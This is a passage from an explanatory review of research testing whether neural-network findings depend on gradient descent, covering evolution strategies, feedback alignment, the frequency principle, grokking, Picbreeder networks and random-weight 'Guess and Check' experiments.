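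This evidence doesn't show which part of the recipe is responsible. Models often needed very different training to reach the same behaviour. For the submarine models on OLMo, unmixed preference training needed 368 examples, unmixed transcript training needed about 1,000, and integrated training needed about 385,000, most of them unrelated to submarines. The integrated models also used a lower learning rate and started from an earlier version of OLMo. Any of these differences might explain why the integrated models were hard to interpret.

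The comparison between mixed and unmixed data sometimes changed other training settings too. For Italian food on OLMo, the mixed preference model was trained on 256 examples at a learning rate of 0.000025, while the unmixed one was trained on 2,560 examples at a tenth of that rate, in batches eight times as large. The researchers had to choose between equal behaviour and equal settings, and equal behaviour was the sensible choice for testing interpretability tools. Finding the cause would also require runs that change only one setting, even if the behaviour then differs in strength.

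Regenerating the training data comes closer to changing only one part of the recipe. Szablewski and colleagues retrained some submarine models on fully synthetic examples instead of rewritten answers from existing datasets, keeping the behaviour at a similar rate. The new models were generally less interpretable, although the size of the gap varied a lot. Something in the data other than the behaviour it teaches therefore affects interpretability, but the paper does not identify it.

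### Structures that outlast a change of objective

Some internal structures persist when the training objective changes. Du (2025), in *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, compared base language models, trained only to continue text, with versions trained further to be useful assistants. Both versions stored facts in the same places. The direction in the activations that separates true from false statements was highly similar in both, and the base model's direction worked well for intervening on the assistant. The direction that governs refusal was different and transferred poorly.

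One direction in the model survived further training and another did not, which is evidence against any general rule about directions in transformers. But the assistant starts from the base model's weights, so the truthfulness direction may have survived only because the later training did not disturb it. Training two models from scratch on different objectives would be a harder test, since neither could inherit the direction from the other.

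*Characterizing universal object representations across vision models* offers broader evidence that a finding can survive a change of training objective. It describes each of 162 image models by 50 dimensions and finds that some of these recur across models with different objectives. The recurring dimensions were easier to interpret than those found in few models, and were more closely tied to concepts such as object categories than to colours or textures. They also predicted the activity of neurons in a monkey's visual cortex. Because the models also differed in architecture and data, the recurring dimensions survived changes in all three. This weakens the case for crediting them to any one architecture.

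When the two arms give different results, it is hard to tell which change caused the difference if several were made at once. *Mechanism Shift During Post-training from Autoregressive to Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) compares two next-token models, Qwen2.5 and LLaMA 2, with diffusion models that other researchers had made from them by further training. Each pair shares its base architecture and starting weights, but the objective, the data, the way the model produces text and the optimisation path all changed together. The paper therefore attributes the differences it finds to the adaptation as a whole.

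Training a diffusion model from scratch removes the inherited weights but can bring back other differences. *A Comparative analysis of Layer-wise Representational Capacity in AR and Diffusion LLMs* (2026) calls separating the objective from architecture and initialisation a central challenge for such comparisons. One difficulty is that a next-token model can use only earlier tokens, while a diffusion model works on the whole text at once. Changing the objective therefore also changes which tokens can exchange information, which could reasonably count as a change of architecture.

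## Training without gradient descent

SGD, Adam, Muon and preference training all adjust the weights by following the gradient of a loss. A finding that holds under all of them may still be caused by gradient descent itself, as the equal layers of the two-weight network were. Training with a method that never computes the gradient is a stronger test because it can reveal such a cause. Some of these methods still follow the gradient on average, which makes them a weaker test than those that don't.

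### How an evolution strategy and a local rule set weights

An evolution strategy keeps one list of weights, $\theta$. At each step it draws $n$ lists of random numbers, $\varepsilon_1$ to $\varepsilon_n$, and makes $n$ copies of the network, adding $\sigma\varepsilon_i$ to the weights of copy $i$, where $\sigma$ is a small constant. It runs each copy on the task and records the loss. Then it moves the original weights towards the changes that gave low losses and away from those that gave high ones:

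$$\theta \;\leftarrow\; \theta - \frac{\alpha}{n\sigma}\sum_{i=1}^{n} L(\theta+\sigma\varepsilon_i)\,\varepsilon_i$$

Suppose a network has a single weight, currently 1, and its loss is $(w-3)^2$. With $\sigma = 0.1$ and two copies whose random numbers are 1 and −1, the copies have weights of 1.1 and 0.9 and losses of 3.61 and 4.41. Multiplying each loss by its copy's random number and adding the results gives −0.8, and dividing that by $n\sigma = 0.2$ gives −4. The true gradient at that point, $2(w-3)$, is also −4.

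Averaged over its random draws, an evolution strategy takes a gradient step on a smoothed version of the loss, where the value at each point is the average loss around it. With many more copies than weights and a small noise scale $\sigma$, the method is close to ordinary gradient descent, so swapping it for SGD changes little. With few copies, each step is mostly random.

Local learning rules come from a different line of research. The usual way to compute the gradient, backpropagation, sends the output error backwards through the same weights that carried the signal forwards. Neuroscientists doubt that a brain could do this, so they looked for rules that use only signals available at each connection. One of them is feedback alignment. Take a network with one hidden layer:

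$$h = f(W_1 x), \qquad \hat y = W_2 h, \qquad e = \hat y - y$$

Here $f$ is the non-linear function, $y$ is the right output and $e$ is the error. To find the gradient for $W_1$, backpropagation multiplies the error by $W_2^\top$. Feedback alignment multiplies it by a table $B$ instead, which the researcher fills with random numbers before training and never changes:

$$\Delta W_2 = -\alpha\, e\, h^\top, \qquad \Delta W_1 = -\alpha\,\big(B e \odot f'(W_1 x)\big)\,x^\top$$

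The symbol $\odot$ means multiplication entry by entry. At first the hidden layer receives more or less arbitrary corrections. It can still learn because these corrections change $h$ in a way that tends to bring $W_2$ into rough agreement with $B^\top$. After that, the corrections point roughly in a direction that reduces the loss. The output layer follows its exact gradient throughout, so this swap removes the gradient only from the earlier layers.

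Even so, the swap is enough to break the equality in the two-weight network. The update of $w_1$ now contains a fixed number $b$ where the gradient would contain $w_2$. If the steps are infinitely small, the quantity that stays constant is no longer $w_1^2 - w_2^2$ but

$$\tfrac{1}{2}w_1^2 - b\,w_2$$

If both weights start at 0.1 and $b$ is 0.5, training ends with weights of about 1.57 and 2.55. Their product is 4, which fits the data, but the weights are no longer equal.

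### Identifying the learning rule from a trained network

Neuroscientists can record activity while an animal learns, but they don't know the learning rule. *Identifying Learning Rules From Neural Network Observables* (2020) investigated which measurements would reveal it, using artificial networks in which the rule was known. It collected summary statistics of weights, activations and changes in each layer's activity during training, from networks with various architectures, loss functions and starting weights. Simple classifiers could distinguish classes of learning rule using any one of these three kinds of statistic, even in architectures held out from their training data. Activations from several hundred units, measured at fairly wide intervals, looked like a good basis for identifying learning rules in a real brain.

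The architecture alone therefore does not determine these statistics. The rules may still lead to the same features and circuits, since a classifier can tell the rules apart by a consistent difference that has little to do with how the network solves its task. The classifiers also used measurements taken during training, whereas interpretability researchers often have only the finished network.

*Distinguishing Learning Rules with Brain Machine Interfaces* (2022) compared supervised learning with reinforcement learning. For each, it predicted how activity in the hidden layer should change between early and late trials, then correlated the predictions with the observed change. In a linear network, this identified the right rule as long as the feedback used in supervised learning differed enough from the network's actual output weights. If the feedback matches those weights, supervised learning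 follows the gradient exactly and many reinforcement learning rules follow it on average, so the two would predict much the same change.

### Learning low frequencies first

A function on an interval can be written as a sum of waves, with low frequencies giving its broad shape and high frequencies its fine detail. Xu, Zhang and Xiao (2018), in *Training behavior of deep neural network in frequency domain*, observed that neural networks learn the broad shape first, and named this the frequency principle. At each stage of training they measured the relative error at frequency $k$,

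$$\Delta(k) = \frac{|\hat f_\theta(k) - \hat f(k)|}{|\hat f(k)|}$$

where $\hat f(k)$ is the wave of frequency $k$ in the target function and $\hat f_\theta(k)$ is the same wave in the network's output. The principle holds if this error approaches zero at low frequencies before it does so at high ones.

Xu and colleagues trained a network to fit a rounded version of $\sin x + 2\sin 3x + 3\sin 5x$. The network learned the slowest wave first, although the fastest wave is the strongest and a method that simply reduced the largest error first would have begun with it. They found the same order in networks of many widths and depths, with two activation functions, and on photographs and handwritten digits. They suggested that this order was intrinsic to the optimisation of deep networks, but the three training methods they used, gradient descent, SGD and Adam, all follow the gradient.

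Ma, Xu and Zhang (2021), in *Frequency Principle in Deep Learning Beyond Gradient-descent-based Training*, tested whether gradient descent is necessary for networks to learn low frequencies first. They began with four methods, including conjugate gradient and BFGS, that use the gradient but do not step directly along it. The networks still learned the low frequencies first. They then tried three methods that use no gradient, on the target $\sin x + \sin 3x$.

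| Method | How it chooses the next weights | Adjustable numbers in the network |
|---|---|---|
| Powell's method | Finds the lowest loss along one direction after another, updating its set of directions | 301 |
| Particle swarm | Moves many candidate settings through weight space partly at random, steering towards good ones | 1,221 |
| Random local search | Picks any setting within a fixed distance that lowers the loss | 101,401 |

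The network learned $\sin x$ before $\sin 3x$ under all three. So the principle does not require a training method that computes the gradient.

The finding may still depend on something that gradient descent shares with these methods. If the random local search takes short steps, every step it accepts goes downhill, and the average accepted step points straight downhill, so the search resembles a noisy form of gradient descent. Powell's method and the particle swarm differ more from gradient descent, but Ma and colleagues ran them only on tiny networks with a target made of two waves, and show one plot for each method. On handwritten digits, they could use only conjugate gradient and another gradient-based method, with 550 images, because the other algorithms performed badly.

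The starting weights plausibly explain the order. The output of a sigmoid neuron with a small weight is almost a straight line over the interval, and a network can produce rapid waves only with larger weights or a delicate cancellation between neurons. A method that starts from small weights and changes them gradually will therefore tend to pass through smooth functions first, whether or not it uses the gradient. Xu and colleagues' results fit this explanation. When they drew the initial weights with a standard deviation of 10 instead of 0.1, the network's initial output fluctuated wildly and the frequency principle became hard to observe. The network still fitted the training data but did badly on new inputs.

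Zhai (2025), in *Is the Frequency Principle Always Valid?*, got networks to learn high frequencies before low ones. The networks had one hidden layer of 100 ReLU neurons with fixed weights, so SGD trained only the output layer. Their task was to fit functions on a sphere. When the target was zero everywhere, one run learned the low frequencies first and another did so only partly. When the network started from a rapidly oscillating function, $\sin 10\tau \cos 10\phi$ (where $\tau$ and $\phi$ are angles on the sphere), it corrected the high frequencies first. This is unsurprising with a target of zero, because the network only had to erase its initial output, but the order also reversed with a target made of several waves. Zhai concludes that the frequency principle is a tendency and not a rule.

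Zhai's theoretical argument is less convincing than these experiments. It derives a strong preference for low frequencies from the shape of the ReLU function, using a formula for how much of each frequency a ReLU neuron contains. At the third degree, which is one of the lower frequencies on the sphere, the formula gives a positive amount. The integral that defines this amount is actually zero:

$$\int_0^1 t\cdot\frac{5t^3-3t}{2}\,dt = \frac{1-1}{2} = 0$$

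*Machine Learning from a Continuous Viewpoint* (2019) had already found an exception in which a wave of frequency 5 converged before one of frequency 1 under an idealised form of gradient descent. Changing the training method did not change the order in Ma and colleagues' tests, but changing the starting point or the target could reverse it even under gradient descent.

Improving a solution step by step isn't enough to make low frequencies converge first. *Frequency Principle* (2019) points out that conventional numerical schemes for differential equations also work step by step but converge faster at high frequencies. The network itself therefore probably contributes to the effect. The principle describes the order in which a network learns frequencies during training, so it can't be tested with a method that doesn't train gradually, such as drawing complete sets of weights at random until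 one fits.

### Grokking in a kernel machine

A finding can also hold when the network itself is replaced. *Emergence in non-neural models* (2024) studied grokking, the sudden generalisation that networks often show on modular arithmetic, in a kernel machine. A kernel machine stores the training examples and predicts the answer for a new input from that input's similarity to each of them, without using layers of neurons.

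An ordinary kernel machine uses a fixed measure of similarity. A recursive feature machine learns a better one by repeating two steps. It first fits a predictor $f$ to the training data. Then it measures how strongly the predictions respond to each direction in the input,

$$M = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \nabla f(x_i)\,\nabla f(x_i)^\top$$

and refits the predictor with a measure of similarity that gives more weight to the directions that matter. The gradient $\nabla f(x_i)$ in this formula describes how the prediction changes with the input. The method does not use it to move any weights downhill.

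On modular arithmetic, repeating these steps took the machine from near-zero accuracy on new examples to perfect accuracy in a fast transition. Meanwhile $M$ gradually took on a block-circulant form. In a circulant matrix, each row is the row above shifted by one place:

$$\begin{pmatrix} a & b & c\\ c & a & b\\ b & c & a\end{pmatrix}$$

Modular addition has a matching symmetry, because adding 1 to one number and subtracting 1 from the other leaves the sum unchanged. Neural networks that solved the task also learned block-circulant features. A Fourier transform diagonalizes any circulant matrix, so these features may well be related to the Fourier method that interpretability researchers found in a small transformer.

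Grokking and these features therefore need neither a neural network nor gradient descent. The task is a strong candidate for the cause, just as the frequencies of numbers in text explained the Fourier peaks that Fu and colleagues studied. *Emergence in non-neural models* favours a shared mechanism and treats the result as evidence that neural networks also learn features through the matrix $M$. The two explanations are compatible. The result is also consistent with evidence that grokking depends on the optimiser, because the choice of optimiser can still determine whether and when a particular network groks.

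### Bred pictures and their trained copies

The frequency principle and grokking are about how networks learn. In *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025) compared what networks contain after training. Each network stores one picture. It takes a pixel's coordinates and the pixel's distance from the centre, and outputs the pixel's colour. Running the network on every pixel draws the picture. Each hidden neuron also produces one number per pixel, so a researcher can display its complete behaviour as an image.

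One set of networks came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred pictures. A visitor saw 15 images, each generated by a network, and picked one or more favourites. If the visitor picked several, an algorithm called NEAT crossed their networks. It then applied mutations to produce the next generation. NEAT starts with very small networks, and a mutation can change a weight, add a connection or add a neuron, so the architecture evolves along with the weights. Visitors had no fixed target and could publish a picture for others to develop further. The results included pictures of a skull, a butterfly and an apple.

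To compare these networks with trained ones, Kumar and colleagues needed an architecture that both methods could use. In a NEAT network, a connection can run from an early neuron to a much later one, skipping everything between. When the researchers gave the skull's original network random weights and trained it by gradient descent, all three runs got stuck. So they converted the evolved networks into ordinary layered ones, which they call layerization. They sorted the neurons into layers so that each neuron came after those it depended on. They then added neurons that copied each neuron's value forward to the last point where the network used it. They gave a weight of zero to connections that the evolved network lacked. The converted network does exactly the same computation as the original, so an organised solution exists in this architecture.

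The researchers then reset the layered network's weights to random values and trained it to reproduce the evolved picture. They call the method conventional SGD, but each of the 100,000 steps used all 65,536 pixels, so it was plain gradient descent without random batches.

The two skulls look identical, but the networks differ inside. In the evolved network, left-right symmetry appears early and persists through the layers, and separate neurons correspond to the overall shape and to features such as the eyes and mouth. Only 24 of the neuron images in its layered form are new, and the rest are copies. In the trained network, the 12 layers before the output layer contain irregular patterns, and the picture becomes symmetric only at the output layer.

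Kumar and colleagues call this a fractured entangled representation. It is fractured because separate parts of the network handle what could be a single regularity, such as the similarity between the skull's two halves. It is entangled because parts that should be independent affect one another. They call the opposite a unified factored representation.

Changing one weight at a time shows whether the same part of the network draws both sides of the face. If it does, both sides change together, but if separate parts draw them, changing one part breaks the symmetry. In the evolved skull, one weight controlled the height of the mouth and another produced something like a wink. In the evolved apple, a single weight swung the stem around the top of the fruit. Changing weights in the trained skull produced meaningless distortions. The published examples were chosen to show both methods at their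 best, but the researchers also released the full set.

Kumar and colleagues checked whether the trained network might be just as well organised along directions other than single neurons. They redrew its activations along their principal components, the directions in which they vary most, and found only slightly more order. They also changed weights along random directions, a test that does not depend on any choice of axes, and the contrast remained. Networks with only ReLU activations were disorganised too. The main weakness of the comparison is that it relies on looking at images from three networks, without a numerical score for how organised each one is.

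### Gradients or goals

The comparison changes much more than the use of gradients. Gradient descent had to copy a finished image of a skull, while Picbreeder's visitors changed direction whenever they saw something interesting. These visitors also chose which networks survived, and people tend to like symmetry. In the skull's ancestry, symmetry emerged between the 20th and 36th iterations, before anything resembling a face, and later pictures inherited it. Starting with small networks, as NEAT does, probably helped as well. The skull, butterfly and apple are also notable successes among the thousands of interesting images that visitors found.

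Kumar and colleagues discuss most of these points and cite a directly relevant experiment. Woolley and Stanley (2011) ran NEAT without human selection and gave it Picbreeder images as fixed targets. The resulting networks had significantly more neurons and connections than the original networks, which suggests a less organised solution. Together, the experiments fill three cells of a crossed design.

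| | Fixed target picture | People choose, no fixed target |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent | Disorganised | No established method |
| Evolution with NEAT | Larger networks than the originals | Organised |

If gradient descent were the main cause of the tangling, evolution towards a fixed target should have produced networks like the originals, which evolved without one. It apparently did not, so Kumar and colleagues suggest that the lack of a fixed goal may matter more than the choice between NEAT and SGD. However, the networks evolved towards a target were larger, which doesn't necessarily mean they were more tangled, and nobody has tried SGD without a fixed goal.

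Kumar and colleagues also suspect that large language models have fractured representations. GPT-3 correctly added up pencils, pens and erasers in all three attempts, but failed on the same numbers of chickens, ducks and geese. This may mean that it had separate mechanisms for the two sums. GPT-4 no longer makes the mistake, but the researchers point out that its behaviour can't show whether the mechanisms have merged. Examples from models trained only by gradient descent can't show that gradient descent causes the fracturing.

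### Depth and wiring

In *Compositionality Emerges in a Narrow Depth-Connectivity Regime*, Do, Shah and colleagues (2026) kept gradient-based training and changed the network. They took the layered form of a Picbreeder network, preserved the weights that were exactly 0 or 1, which encode its wiring, and reset the rest to random values. They then trained those weights with Adam. With suitable settings, the network became partly organised, and many of its neurons produced symmetric images. But no optimiser they tried recovered the original evolved solution.

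Their second approach needed no evolved network as a guide. They trained a dense network, found pairs of neurons in each layer with very similar images, deleted one of each pair at random and retrained the rest, repeating this several times. For the skull, this reduced the number of weights from 5,477 to 343 and left clearer, more symmetric features. Three standard pruning methods that removed just as many weights did not have this effect, so it mattered which connections remained, as well as how many.

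Depth also affected how organised the networks were. Do and colleagues added or removed up to three layers, keeping the pruning and training settings the same. The most organised network for each picture appeared at one particular depth, and both shallower and deeper networks did worse.

They measured organisation by changing each non-zero weight slightly and asking a vision-language model, which answers questions about images, whether the picture still showed a skull, a butterfly or an apple:

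$$\text{score} = \frac{\text{weights whose change leaves the object recognisable}}{\text{all non-zero weights}}$$

All three standard pruning methods scored 0, while pruning by similarity scored above 0 on every picture. The score quantifies the comparison, which Kumar and colleagues did not do, but it partly measures robustness. A weight that has no effect on the picture counts as a success, even though it is not evidence of how the network reuses its parts. Do and colleagues also found that Muon reached a lower training loss than Adam and that lower losses correlated with higher scores. Since the networks were not matched on loss, the better score could result from fitting the picture better.

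Their theoretical explanation has a more serious problem. They consider a picture that requires $P$ reusable parts and a network with $L$ layers of $W$ neurons, and derive an upper limit on the share $\rho$ of low-loss weight settings that are organised into such parts:

$$\rho \;\le\; \frac{W!}{(W-P)!\;W^{P(L-1)}}$$

The limit falls rapidly as the network gets wider, which is consistent with the failure of large dense networks. But Do and colleagues also claim that at the smallest sufficient width and depth, nearly all low-loss settings are organised, so training has to find one. Their formula rules this out in most cases. For example, with seven parts of two inputs each, the smallest sufficient network is 14 wide and 3 deep, and the limit is about 1.6 in a billion. The case for a favourable range of depth and wiring therefore depends on the experiments.

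Those experiments refute the claim that gradient descent always produces fractured representations. They leave a narrower criticism, that gradient descent finds a disorganised solution when given a dense network and a fixed target, even though an organised one exists. This problem may not be specific to gradients either, if Woolley and Stanley's larger networks were also less organised. The results also do not show that the architecture is entirely responsible. Repeated pruning selects which weights survive during training, so it changes the training method as much as the architecture, and Adam did not reach the evolved solution even with the best wiring.

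It is unclear how much of this carries over to networks that learn many things. When Do and colleagues trained one network on three pictures, the same pruning no longer produced clearly separated features. They suggest that each picture needs its own depth, which a shared network cannot provide. Kumar and colleagues suggest instead that a network trained on a great many pictures of skulls might eventually represent their symmetry once and reuse it. Both could be right, because the skull pictures would be similar to one another.

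### Which networks these methods can train

Do and colleagues worked only with simple layered networks because nobody knows what an organised solution would look like in a convolutional network or a transformer. The networks evolved on Picbreeder are examples of organised solutions for a few small pictures, but there is no comparable collection of evolved language models to check against.

Scale is the main obstacle to training a network without gradient descent. An evolution strategy that uses $n$ copies of a network explores only $n$ random directions at each step. If the network has $N$ weights and $N$ is much larger than $n$, the cosine of the angle between the step and the true gradient is typically about $\sqrt{n/N}$. For 1,000 copies of a network with a billion weights, that is 0.001, so the step is almost perpendicular to the gradient. Progress is still possible, especially if few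 directions matter for the task, but training a language model from scratch this way would be extremely slow.

Other methods restrict the architecture. Equilibrium propagation, for example, trains networks whose neurons keep influencing one another until their activity settles. The network settles once freely and once with its output nudged towards the right answer, and the method updates each weight from the difference in activity between the two states. In its standard form, every connection must have the same strength in both directions. An ordinary transformer passes information through its layers once without settling, so testing a finding about transformers with this method would require changing the architecture as well as the training method.

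## Networks with randomly drawn weights

Evolution strategies and random local search do not use gradients, but they still improve the weights step by step. A researcher can remove this search too by drawing all the weights at random. Anything the resulting networks have in common must then come from the architecture, the data or the distribution of the draws, because no optimiser was used.

An untrained network uses a single random draw of weights, regardless of what the network computes, and shows whether a structure exists before any learning. Guess and Check redraws the weights until a network gets every training example right, then keeps that network. This method shows what a typical solution looks like, so it directly tests the claim that most weight settings that fit the data share some property.

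### What guessing costs

Suppose the training data are 16 images from two classes. A function that labelled images by tossing a coin would get them all right with probability

$$\left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^{16} = \frac{1}{65536}$$

The chance of labeling every image correctly at random is about 1 in 4.3 billion for 32 images from two classes, and 1 in $10^{30}$ for 30 images from ten classes. Guess and Check experiments therefore use very few images.

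Real networks do not behave like coin tosses, however. Take a single neuron with two inputs, each 1 or −1, that outputs the sign of $w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + b$. There are 16 ways to label the four possible inputs. Drawing $w_1$, $w_2$ and $b$ uniformly between −1 and 1 gives these probabilities:

| Labelling | How many there are | Probability of each |
|---|---|---|
| Constant, or a copy or reversal of one input | 6 | 1/12 |
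| One of the four inputs labelled differently from the rest | 8 | 1/16 |
| XOR and its reverse | 2 | 0 |

A random function would give each labelling a probability of 1/16. Random weights favour the simplest labellings slightly and never produce XOR.

### The volume hypothesis

The preference for simple functions is much stronger in deep networks. According to *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* (Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko, 2026), Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2019) found that some functions are many orders of magnitude more likely than others under random weights, and that the probability falls roughly exponentially as complexity increases. Mingard and colleagues (2021) argued that SGD finds a given function about as often as random sampling would, which would make the optimiser a minor source of bias. Their argument relies on strong assumptions, such as infinitely wide networks.

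*Understanding Generalization through Visualizations* (2020) reports training one image network with eleven gradient methods and two methods that do not use gradients. Every version generalised far better than a linear model. The paper concludes that the shape of the loss matters more to generalisation than the choice of optimiser.

In *Loss Landscapes are All You Need*, Chiang, Ni and colleagues (2023) turned this idea into the volume hypothesis, which holds that if good solutions fill most of the space of weight settings that fit the data, almost any method that finds a fit will find a good one. They tested it on LeNet, a small convolutional network, with more than 10,000 weights and only 2 to 32 training images from two classes. A method called Guess and Check drew each weight uniformly between −1 and 1, repeating until the network fit the training images. Bad solutions exist, since a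 network of this size can fit every training image and still misclassify 10,000 test images. But the networks found by random drawing reached a test accuracy comparable to that of networks trained with SGD.

The comparison depended on one adjustment. Call the network's output for the right class minus its output for the wrong class the margin, $m$. The loss on an image is then

$$L = \log\left(1+e^{-m}\right)$$

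Doubling the weights of the last layer doubles every margin. If the network already classifies every training image correctly, this lowers the loss without changing any classification. Chiang and colleagues therefore normalised the weights of each layer before computing the loss, sorted the networks into bins by this normalised loss, and compared SGD with random draws inside each bin. They acknowledge in the slides for a talk on the paper that SGD would do much better without the bins, because most randomly drawn networks have higher losses.

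Chiang and colleagues also used methods that search near the current best weights, which made larger training sets feasible. These methods also generalised about as well as SGD, but they point out that this does not directly support the volume hypothesis, because a method that improves its weights step by step may have a bias of its own.

### A training run that stopped too early

Peleg and Hein repeated the comparison with 2,000 LeNets for each method, all fitted to the same 16 MNIST images of the digits 0 and 7. When SGD started from weights drawn between −1 and 1, as in the earlier work, it reached an average test accuracy of 83.6 per cent, against 82.8 per cent for random draws. With a standard initialisation, SGD reached 96.3 per cent, while the accuracy of the random draws hardly changed.

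The large initial weights had stopped SGD almost as soon as it fitted the data. The loss pushes a margin upwards with a strength of

$$-\frac{dL}{dm} = \frac{1}{1+e^{m}}$$

which is almost 0.5 when the margin is 0.01. In a ReLU network without biases, multiplying one layer's weights by 5 multiplies the output by 5. LeNet has five layers, so weights five times as large throughout make the output $5^5$, or 3,125, times as large. The margin of 0.01 becomes about 31, and the push falls to about 3 in 100 trillion. SGD then has almost no gradient left to follow, although the network has barely separated the two classes for its size. With the standard initialisation, the outputs start smaller and SGD goes on widening the margin long after it has fitted every image.

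Guess and Check is not affected by the scale of the weights, because scaling a layer never changes which class has the larger output. The two methods therefore agreed because of a setting that disabled SGD. The poorly tuned arm created a false agreement rather than the false difference researchers usually worry about. This was harder to notice because both arms had reached 100 per cent training accuracy. Comparing the SGD arm with SGD's usual results on the same task would have exposed the problem.

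Binning networks by normalised loss made the comparison worse. With proper initialisation, the normalised losses of SGD-trained and randomly drawn networks differ so much that few bins contain both. Comparing only networks with equal normalised loss also hides part of what SGD contributes, since SGD probably generalises well partly because it tends to reach wide margins. Matching the two groups on loss makes sense for findings about a network's internal structure, but less sense for findings about generalisation.

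Peleg and Hein then started SGD from 500 networks that Guess and Check had already fitted to the data. Average test accuracy rose from 82.5 to 95 per cent, although the networks fitted all 16 images both before and after. In this setting, the best solutions therefore fill only a small part of the space that fits the data, and random draws rarely find them. This counts against the strong form of the volume hypothesis but is consistent with a weaker version, in which a typical random solution generalises fairly well without an optimiser. The random solutions' average of 82.5 per cent is well above chance, which is about 50 per cent for two classes of nearly equal size.

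### Width helps SGD, and depth hurts both

Peleg and Hein also varied the architecture, giving them a crossed design. They used LeNet, a small ResNet and a plain layered network on pairs of classes from MNIST and CIFAR-10 (a collection of small colour photographs). For each training-set size, they averaged over four sets of images, fitting 100 networks per method to each set.

Wider networks trained with SGD were more accurate in every case. The LeNets used on MNIST ranged from 269 to 43,746 parameters. Randomly drawn networks had about the same accuracy at every width, apart from a slight improvement among the narrowest LeNets on CIFAR-10. The chance that a draw would fit the data also stayed about the same. Peleg and Hein therefore attribute the benefit of width to SGD.

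Chiang and colleagues reported that random draws improve with width too. Peleg and Hein attribute this to the normalisation, which divides the margin by the product of the layers' Frobenius norms. The Frobenius norm of a weight table is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. A table with 1s on its diagonal and 0s elsewhere passes its input on unchanged, but its norm is 2 if it has 4 rows and 10 if it has 100. With five such layers, the divisor would be 32 in the narrow network and 100,000 in the wide one, although neither stretches its input. Networks of different widths in the same bin are therefore not comparable.

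Peleg and Hein divided instead by an estimate of how strongly the output can respond to a small change in the image. Within a bin of this second measure, randomly drawn networks did worse as width increased. Because the two normalisations led to opposite results, they based their conclusions on plain test accuracy, which requires neither.

Adding layers, by contrast, always made random draws generalise worse and made them less likely to fit the data. SGD got worse or stayed the same, so Peleg and Hein attribute the harm to the architecture. This is convincing where both methods got worse. But on easy tasks such as telling 0 from 7, SGD made up for the extra depth, so the effect of depth also depended on the training method. Peleg and Hein do not claim that depth is harmful in general, and expect deeper networks to do well with enough data. In matrix factorisation, a simplified model of a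 neural network, *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* (2025) proves that depth helps Guess and Check and width hurts it.

### Estimating random solutions for larger training sets

Pakman and colleagues estimated what Guess and Check would produce on training sets far too large to run it on. They restricted every weight to 1 or −1, which leaves $2^{75958}$ possible settings of the weights for their smallest network. They then used the Wang–Landau algorithm from statistical physics to estimate $g(A,Q)$, the number of settings with training accuracy $A$ and test accuracy $Q$.

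The algorithm starts with a rough guess for $g$ and walks through the settings by flipping a few weights at a time. It accepts a move from $(A,Q)$ to $(A',Q')$ with probability

$$\min\left(1,\ \frac{g(A,Q)}{g(A',Q')}\right)$$

and after each step raises its estimate of $g$ for the current pair. Pairs it has visited often become harder to enter, which drives the walk towards rare ones. Once it visits all pairs about equally often, the algorithm makes smaller corrections, and it stops when these are tiny. Among the settings with perfect training accuracy, the most common test accuracy is what a random draw would typically reach.

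The figures below are test accuracies in per cent for the smallest network. Fashion-MNIST contains small pictures of clothing.

| Data | Training images | Random solution | Gradient training | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 30 | 28.5 | 58.7 | 30.2 |
| MNIST | 300 | 66.6 | 83.2 | 16.6 |
| MNIST | 600 | 75.0 | 88.5 | 13.5 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 30 | 31.7 | 58.8 | 27.1 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 300 | 62.1 | 76.5 | 14.4 |
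| Fashion-MNIST | 600 | 67.3 | 76.4 | 9.1 |

Pakman and colleagues conclude that the optimiser's bias dominates when data are scarce and that the architecture matters more as the amount of data grows. This would reconcile Peleg and Hein's results with those of Yang and colleagues (2026), who used larger training sets and found that typical solutions often generalise at least as well as SGD's. Fan, Sandlund and Ko (*Sharp Minima Can Generalize*, 2025) also report that more data makes the regions that generalise well relatively larger.

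The shrinking accuracy gap is weaker evidence than it looks, because all accuracies rise with more data, which leaves less room for a difference. The ratio of errors moved in opposite directions on the two datasets. On MNIST, the random solution made 1.7 times as many errors as gradient training with 30 images and 2.2 times as many with 600. On Fashion-MNIST, the ratio fell from 1.7 to 1.4. Gradient training also used Adam, with a technique for handling binary weights, so the comparison provides little evidence about plain SGD.

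Peleg and Hein found that width helps only through SGD, but Pakman and colleagues found that increasing width also improved random solutions. Pakman and colleagues attribute the disagreement to the particular networks and datasets. If they are right, Peleg and Hein's finding does not hold for architectures in general.

### Whether training preserves the initial bias

Some researchers study an architecture's bias directly by drawing the weights of many networks at random and seeing which functions are common. They expect trained networks to favour the same functions, which requires training to preserve the bias. In *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?*, Das, Beneventano and colleagues (2026) tested how much of the starting point survives training. They trained the same nine-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10 from initial weights of 25 different sizes.

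With SGD at a low learning rate and batches of 128 images, every network fitted more than 99.5 per cent of the training data, but test accuracy fell from 85.0 per cent with the smallest initial weights to 58.6 per cent with the largest. Training for 5,000 epochs (passes through the data) instead of 300 barely changed this spread. With Adam, AdamW and Muon, test accuracy varied by only 4.0 to 4.7 points. With SGD, the spread vanished and accuracy reached 94.2 per cent when training used a higher learning rate, momentum, weight decay and artificially varied images.

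The two-weight network shows why. Its difference $w_1^2 - w_2^2$, which infinitely small steps preserve, is a trace of the starting point. Suppose the steps have a finite size $\alpha$, and weight decay also shrinks both weights by a factor of $1-\alpha\lambda$ at each step. If $s$ is again the factor shared by the two gradients, one step changes the difference to

$$w_1'^2 - w_2'^2 = \left[(1-\alpha\lambda)^2 - \alpha^2 s^2\right]\left(w_1^2 - w_2^2\right)$$

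Under SGD without weight decay, the difference shrinks by a fraction $\alpha^2s^2$ per step. At a learning rate of 0.001, $\alpha^2$ is one millionth, and $s$ approaches zero as the network fits the data. Weight decay shrinks the difference by a fraction of about $2\alpha\lambda$ per step, whether or not the network has fitted the data. Under SGD, the terms proportional to $\alpha$ cancel because of the ratio between the two updates. Adam does not keep that ratio, so it changes the difference in proportion to $\alpha$.

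Das and colleagues conclude that a trained network's bias is the architecture's initial bias, filtered by training. If so, a preference measured on random weights may be weak evidence about networks trained with a modern recipe. It would be stronger evidence about networks trained slowly without weight decay.

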